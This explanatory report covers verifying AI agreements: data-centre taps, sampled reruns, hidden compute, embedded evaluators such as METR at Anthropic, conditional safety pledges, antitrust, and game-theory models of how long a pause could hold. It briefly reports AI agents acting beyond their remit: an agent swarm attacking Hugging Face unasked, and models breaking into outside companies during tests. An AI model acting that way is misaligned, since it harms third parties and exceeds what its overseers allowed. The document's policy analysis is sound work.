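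1. Engineers put taps on the cables that connect the chips to the outside world. Each tap converts the traffic into *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the data change but do not reveal the data.
2. The verifier and the developer both receive the hashes. The developer computes them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the traffic and declares what the chips were doing at each time.
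4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer has to feed the matching traffic into sealed test equipment inside its own data centre. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the developer fails the check.
5. The test equipment consists of at least three small clusters of computers. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster reruns the declared work, compares the result with the recorded one and checks whether the work followed the rules.
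6. If the clusters agree, they release a short verdict in a format that both sides have approved in advance.

The proposal deals with the transparency–security trade-off by keeping all confidential data inside the building. It also doesn't require the two sides to find a complex chip that they both trust. Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to build such a chip, because arms control engineers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

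Verifiers can reduce the computation they need by rerunning a random sample of a training run. Suppose a developer declares a run with a million segments, and 1 percent of the declarations are false. A verifier that reruns 300 random segments has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false declaration, while repeating only 0.03 percent of the work. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false declarations and hardly at all on the length of the run.

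To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment, the verifier needs a number of checks equal to about 3 divided by the share of segments that are false, so 300 checks if 1 percent are false and 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. If a single false segment could do the damage in a run of about a million, 300 checks would have only a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations, such as a secret training run, but poor at catching a single forbidden request.

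Deterrence may take fewer checks. In the earlier repeated game, an 11 percent chance of detection was enough when monitoring was free, and 12 random checks provide that chance if 1 percent of segments are false. But a cheater in that game stood to lose nine times what he could gain, and a state that hoped for a decisive lead would be harder to deter. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a system that uses random reruns to keep strangers honest when they rent out spare chips. The system holds back their recent earnings as a deposit, but rival states would have to find some other penalty.

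The equipment also looks affordable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note that Cankaya updated in April 2026, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of its price, and taps on the much busier inside connections about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the outside taps and $20 million to $150 million for the inside ones. To check a large training run, the verifier would need either the inside taps or a sealed perimeter around the whole cluster.

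These are the designers' own estimates, and they cover only the taps. The complete system also needs guards, tamper checks, storage for the recorded traffic and defences against hidden radio or power-line signals. Cankaya's target is a total below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

Rerunning the work could cost more than the sampling arithmetic implies. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip. At that rate, 300 checks would cost three times as much as the whole run of a million segments. Cankaya proposes rerunning the work on ordinary AI chips that have no access to the developer's claimed result, and using a simple trusted device to compare the two results. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match without access to the claimed result.

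### Faults that look like cheating

Rerunning an AI computation can give different results even when no one has cheated, because AI chips round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, shows that software can predict these differences and reproduce them exactly. The developer would have to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together.

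*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a system that measures how well a permitted computation predicts the recorded output, rather than requiring an exact match. The better the prediction, the less information from undeclared work could be hidden in the output.

Other mismatches will remain, and they could come from cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a software bug, so the verifier again has to balance false alarms against missed violations. The verifier could also cause faults deliberately, because each one can leak a tiny amount of information. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults and a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but leaves the details to negotiators, who might find them harder to settle than the price of the equipment.

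### Compute that nobody declared

Random checks work in a declared data centre because the verifier can sample from a complete record, but a hidden data centre appears in no record. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a forbidden cluster, and one of them does. Visiting 300 at random would find it 30 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding it would take 950 visits. Some of the buildings will be military bases or weapons laboratories, where a visit could reveal secrets unrelated to AI. Inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces raised a similar concern.

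Network taps do not solve this problem, because inspectors can attach them only to data centres they know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such taps to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Older chips are harder to track because developers already own millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If half a percent of those were missing from the records, about 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for a very large secret project.

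Satellites and studies of the power grid might find a secret site with more than 50,000 chips, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that an agreement could depend on finding smaller ones. Hiding a site can still create a risk of leaks. A state that put a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, for example, might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's employees could talk. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers therefore matter most where the technical methods are weakest, although nobody can predict how often they would succeed.

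The search also has to cover every country with enough chips, including those that have not signed. Otherwise a developer could rent compute abroad, and even perfect monitoring at home would not detect this. Concentrating chips in fewer countries and buildings would make the search cheaper, but governments that lost their own data centres would have to trust the others to give them access.

### Whether the price will rise

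*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides could check. But it predicts severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be feasible even if states needed them very soon, because inspectors' access can often replace missing technology. States that signed an agreement before the equipment was ready would spend less on developing it, but they would have to disclose more to inspectors, which is often what rival states are least willing to do.

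Disclosure could remain a problem even with the equipment. Cankaya's test clusters would handle model weights and customers' data, so almost any leak to the verifier would be unacceptable. Putting a test room in every data centre keeps the data on site but adds more places where something can go wrong. Many of the favourable estimates come from people who design these systems or want an agreement, and no outsider has yet tested a complete version by attacking it. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, conclude that states could "eventually" have six working layers of verification, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

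Better algorithms and chips may also make verification more expensive, because developers can reach the same capability with less hardware. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 20,000 chips, and that number falls by two thirds each year. After three years, it takes about 740. If a state has 2 million declared chips, the forbidden run has shrunk from 1 percent of the total to 0.037 percent, and the verifier needs about 8,100 random checks instead of 300, which is still less than 1 percent of a million segments. But the 20,000 chips missing from the records could now support 27 secret projects instead of one, and each would fit in a much smaller building.

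Distributed training, in which several small data centres work on one model, would make undeclared compute even harder to find, because inspectors could no longer ignore small sites. So progress in AI raises the cost of finding undeclared compute much faster than the cost of checking declared work.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep any fixed level of AI capability out of reach forever. They would use it to monitor the most advanced projects while others prepare defences against what those projects can do. If the defences took longer, states could also limit the production of new chips, which Baker and colleagues describe as costly but which would keep verification manageable for longer.

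## Outside evaluators and slowdown pledges among AI companies

Nobody has yet tested a complete technical system for checking AI commitments, so AI companies have started with human evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were working inside the company with almost the same access as its own employees. These *embedded evaluators* check, among other things, whether the company keeps its safety promises. Its rivals have reason to care whether it does, because a promise to slow down is expensive to keep if no other company slows down.

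### Why companies made their pledges conditional

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its *alignment*, or how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

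*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Its rivals would still release their models on the same dates, so the public would get a more carefully developed model from only one company.

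In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks caution can also benefit a company. He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few did, he writes, the other companies nearly always became more interested in that practice. This probably works best for practices that take little time or money. A company that falls months behind may lose more customers and recruits than its caution attracts.

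Companies have responded to this problem by tying their promises to what their rivals do. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company promised not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards, and other developers followed with similar policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, to let it lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.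 Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A conditional pledge works somewhat like Tit for Tat, because it lets a company stop making sacrifices when others cheat. But the company needs to know what the others are doing. OpenAI's condition is fairly easy to check, since a release is public and outsiders can test the safeguards. Anthropic's is harder to check, because the size of its lead depends partly on models that its rivals have not released.

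A mistake about one company can also end the arrangement for all of them. Suppose six companies each promise to go slowly as long as the other five do, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of appearing to cheat when it hasn't. The chance that a false alarm ends the arrangement within a year is about 26 percent.

Outsiders also have to keep track of what a company has promised. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had not published everything the original promise covered. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level. The main version history did not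 mention that Anthropic had removed the original promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed the change.

### Amodei's plan for making promises checkable

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

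He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

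Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Days later, OpenAI agreed that outside assessors should have "editorial independence" and promised a similar scheme. Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

An embedded evaluator can check some promises easily. If a company says it won't begin a training run before January, someone with access to its internal systems can see whether the run has started. Other promises take more judgment to check. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research that would make the next generation more capable. An evaluator would have to decide which kind of work each project was, and many projects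 could be both.

Before this, evaluators depended on what a company chose to hand over. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence METR had for reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this evidence to test Anthropic's reasoning, but it would have had trouble finding anything Anthropic had left out.

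METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so they would have written their report without it if they had left after two days.

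In a trust dilemma, where each company would go slowly if it believed the others were doing the same, a believable report from an outside evaluator that everyone is going slowly may be enough. If each company would rather race ahead while the others wait, someone also has to penalize companies that break the pledge, which an evaluator cannot do alone.

### What METR may see and publish

The terms of METR's access came out of a dispute. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. One of the two people said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

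Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that it left methods, conclusions and publications to evaluators it had worked with before, but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones until they had learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic then announced.

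| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second level | METR |

METR's staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to the company's internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

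This last right gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, because METR can tell readers when it considers a redaction unjustified, even though they can't judge the missing passage themselves. The arrangement still relies on METR being willing to object and on readers believing METR over Anthropic.

### Six people and a billion dollars

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, or at least $200 million a year each if spread evenly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Its planned minimum investment is little more than 1 percent of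 that. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Skilled people's time is scarcer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them, while six researchers with as much information as employees will spend most of their time trying to keep up. He would still rather have the researchers there than not.

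Anthropic's review of its own cyber tests shows how much material there can be to check. Its staff went through 141,000 test runs before concluding that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. At five minutes per run, reading them all would take about 11,750 hours, or a full year's work for all six of METR's staff. A random sample of 300 would be much faster to read, but if ten of the runs contained a break-in, the sample would have only a 2 percent chance of including one.

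Software can search the records for suspicious runs, and the evaluators can focus on the promises that matter most. Six people may be enough to confirm that a large training run hasn't begun, but they are probably too few to show that nothing dangerous has happened anywhere in the company.

### Trade secrets

Disclosure has been harder to settle than money. The companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, perhaps by going to work there. They have discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

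Both measures would reduce the value of the check. Staff may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening, which is why METR had asked for private interviews. A ban on working for more than one company at a time would also stop the companies from sharing an evaluator the way merchants at the medieval fair shared a judge. The companies want separate teams so that nobody knows the secrets of more than one of them.

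Anthropic's agreement already includes a version of this separation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

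How much the missing information matters depends on what the company has promised. An evaluator can check whether training has been delayed without knowing a model's architecture, but she might need to know it to judge whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions, since this can depend on how the model works internally. Without customers' data, she also can't see for herself how people misuse the model. The people who spoke to Reuters said more generally that information companies regard as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous a model is.

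An evaluator can also leak secrets without meaning to. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But evaluators become more attractive targets as they gain more access, and companies will have to trust their security as well as their discretion.

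The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for making the commitment but argues that they are not delivering "the full promise of employee-like access". He attributes this mostly to intellectual property, which makes access expensive and annoying to provide even for a well-meaning company. His explanation fits METR's agreement, which excludes architecture but includes much of what an ordinary employee would see. METR promised to describe the limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

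### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who publishes damaging findings risks not being invited back. Suppose publishing would improve her reputation by an amount worth 2 to her, but carries a 30 percent chance of losing access worth 10. Her expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain of 2, so she has a reason to soften the report even if nobody asks her to.

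METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions in their report on the Hugging Face attack. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

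Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. In September, Anthropic was discussing a pilot that METR and other nonprofits would fund themselves. In the long run, it would prefer government money or a common fund. Either would help only if Anthropic also lost the power to choose its evaluators.

In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A harsh evaluation could therefore hurt a part of Accenture's business that is probably much larger than its paid evaluation work. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture will find it hard to meet the second condition as long as it makes money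 from Claude. METR comes closer to meeting it, but still needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building.

In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions, including control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. If a law required companies to give evaluators access, a company could not punish an evaluator by withdrawing it. The 30 percent chance in the example would fall towards zero, and she would have no reason to soften her report.

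### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord contains four safety measures, including internal controls and independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It sets no standard for the evaluations, provides no penalties and names no auditors.

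The accord brought six companies to the same terms, which can be the hardest part of an agreement, but the terms were so vague that the companies gave up very little by accepting them. A company could hire a friendly auditor for a brief visit and still claim to have complied. The only penalty for failing an audit would be some damage to the company's reputation, and only if someone published the result.

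The signatories differed in what they had done beyond signing the accord. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR was the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access and that OpenAI had promised a similar approach. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the accord, but rivals cannot tell from a signature how fast a company is working.

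Recent incidents show how slowly information gets out without a standing check. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an enquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test, and blamed a configuration error. A rival that had promised to go slowly only while the others behaved safely might not have learned about the Gemini break-ins for four months.

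Anthropic had proposed a stricter system in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that would require large developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. The deadline would shorten the delay considerably, but only for incidents the developer had noticed.

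### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

A joint slowdown could get the companies into legal trouble even if they all supported the slowdown. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to limit the pace of new models could fall under that ban. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Until the companies get that support, each has to weigh the benefit of an agreement against the cost of investigations and lawsuits.

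Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's rule against competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would probably find shared safety standards easier to defend than a shared timetable, but a company that is afraid of falling behind most needs its rivals to agree to the timetable.

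The legal risk adds to the cost of bargaining and also affects monitoring. To verify a slowdown, companies would have to exchange information about their training plans. Similar exchanges helped the sugar refiners keep prices up, and the Supreme Court eventually outlawed most of their institute's practices. An independent evaluator could reduce the problem by reporting only whether each company had kept its promise.

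Another objection, a political one, is that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made this charge against Amodei's proposals of June 2026, comparing them to an approval process that drug companies designed to be so expensive that nobody could sell cheaper generics. The same suspicion applies to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei writes that it would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, and a cartel member could say much the same about a limit on output.

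Anthropic's June framework would partly address this objection by exempting small firms. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below these limits would not have to pay for audits until it grew into a serious competitor.

When sugar refiners limited competition, their customers paid more and got nothing in return. If racing makes an AI disaster more likely, much of the harm would fall on people who neither build nor buy the models, so a slowdown could benefit them even if it also benefited the companies. This argument holds only if the companies use the time for safety. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more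 than 100 others. An evaluator could confirm such transfers fairly easily, and a company that merely wanted less competition would have little reason to make them.

### Five principles for a law

A law could avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same rule do not have to agree with one another. It would also save them the trouble of negotiating. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for one:

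1. Developers assess the risks before they release a leading model, and also when they start training one or using it internally. They publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that the government licenses, test the models and audit the developers. Authorities can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
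4. A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's capability, and authorities can stop training or deployment if a developer does not meet them.

The first and third principles mostly help authorities detect violations. The second and fifth add a serious penalty, which the companies' pledges lack. Amodei would also let states pass laws stricter than the federal one and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

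The fourth principle asks for much more than Anthropic's 14-day experiment. If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12 percent of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three quarters of it. Staff could keep using the older model for research during the wait, so progress would fall by less than that. But the longer the wait, the more a company gains by secretly cutting it short, so the evaluators would have to watch more closely.

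Thezvi supports most of these ideas but doubts they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He does not see how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, or even Anthropic would find hard to game. As evidence, he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept its own policy alongside it. Evaluators inside the company might notice when its practice differs from its report, which is one reason he calls them a partial answer.

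Others think the proposal is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) finds it more detailed than what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have proposed, but quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to impose one.

Amodei rejects even a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Reliable verification could at least weaken the first reason, the only one that depends on what others do, but the other two would remain even if every developer could prove that it had stopped. Thezvi would therefore like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If not, better monitoring could help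 secure a slower pace, but it would not persuade him to stop.

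## How long an agreement to pause AI development could hold

Anthropic delayed its next model by about six weeks, but a pause between the United States and China might have to last for years. In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, the two countries stop development in 2035, when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long such a pause could last if either country might secretly break it. Trust is only part of the answer, because a pause becomes harder to enforce each month even when both countries keep it.

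### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's main example, one country (the leader) is six months ahead of the other (the follower). Both stop research that would make their models more capable but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it does its own research and copies what the leader already knows. At first, copying provides 81 percent of its progress. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still pausing.

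In a simpler version, where the follower's own research has a constant speed and it had been keeping pace with the leader,

catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the start. If *u* is 4, catching up takes about twice the original lag. A follower that copies almost nothing needs only the original lag, so it leaves the leader less time to react.

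Both countries can keep building data centres during the pause. In the example, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity it had on the first day, while the gap between the two countries' models is unchanged. It would catch up in 8.61 months, or in 5.74 months if it started cheating after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within this response window.

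In Gan's equations, the length of time a pause could hold shrinks only because research capacity grows. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would be costly, but it would therefore keep that length of time constant.

### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

- *C* = 2.5 if both keep the pause
- *T* = 3.2 if it advances alone and the other does not respond in time
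- *R* = 1.0 if both race
- *S* = 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances

These payoffs come from assumptions about what governments want and fear. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control of the world is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one advances alone and gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of this value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. For example, advancing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

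This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Suppose that monitoring would expose a cheat *m* times a month on average and that the response window is *w* months. The chance of exposing the cheat in time is then 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). If that happens, the other country restarts and both race. The deterrence condition is

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w*

and the participation condition is

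*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η

where η is what each country pays per unit of *m*. With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383, and Gan sets η at 27. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, so it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
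| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less to each country than the race it was supposed to prevent. The two conditions meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long.

The monitoring in the table gives only a 32 percent chance of exposing a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If a rival insisted on a 90 percent chance from the first day, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it, so this agreement would never start if governments wanted near-certain detection.

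### What would lengthen or shorten the pause

The next table changes one assumption of Gan's main example at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
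| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the follower would not have enough time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the game no longer applies.

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying this reduction to the game's 10 percent risk raises *C* from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries can then spend more on monitoring and have less reason to cheat, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than 27 percent.

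A follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts six months behind. In that case, a pause could begin only if monitoring became cheaper. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months would be enough. If the two countries also have equally capable models, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so the pause can hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. The pause can last until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it cannot start if a six-month lead is enough.

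### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that the calibration is illustrative and that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Changing the risks greatly changes the dates. In the simulation behind the example, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race. The follower knows this, so at first no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the leader's threat to resume racing believable, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that monitoring becomes too expensive almost immediately.

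The monitoring cost covers only resources, but in arms control the harder problem has often been that inspections reveal secrets. Suppose inspections also exposed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, regardless of how often inspections took place. Each country would then support monitoring that produced at most 1.2/27, or 0.044, findings a month, and the pause could hold only until about month 12.

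Gan also treats the follower as having won once it overtakes the paused leader. But in the same simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, after 39.6 months, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. A follower that cares only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating.

The game treats each review date separately and assumes that a pause both countries keep will run to its end. If the countries knew the pause would become unenforceable at month 18.9, they would value the earlier months less, and one might cheat sooner. But the prospect of renewing the agreement could give both a reason to comply. This is a working paper by a single economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. Its argument that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates it gives.

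### If neither country wants to advance alone

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rival states do not face a prisoner's dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept two premises held by advocates of racing, that *superintelligence* (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, AI might advance too fast for its makers to develop safeguards, and they might lose control of a system that could defeat any army. If they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy.

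On this view, even winning the race is worse than joint restraint. Each state would advance only because it feared that the other would. Suppose it thinks the other will comply with probability *q*. Complying is worth *qC* + (1 − *q*)*S*, and advancing is worth *qT* + (1 − *q*)*R*, so it should comply if

*q* ≥ (*R* − *S*) / [(*C* − *T*) + (*R* − *S*)].

With *C* = 10, *T* = 8, *R* = 2 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 50 percent. If advancing alone is more dangerous, so that *T* is 4, the threshold falls to 25 percent. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to have two entries the wrong way round, since it rewards the state that is left behind. Swapping them gives a threshold of about 11 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order, and its payoffs imply a threshold below 60 percent.

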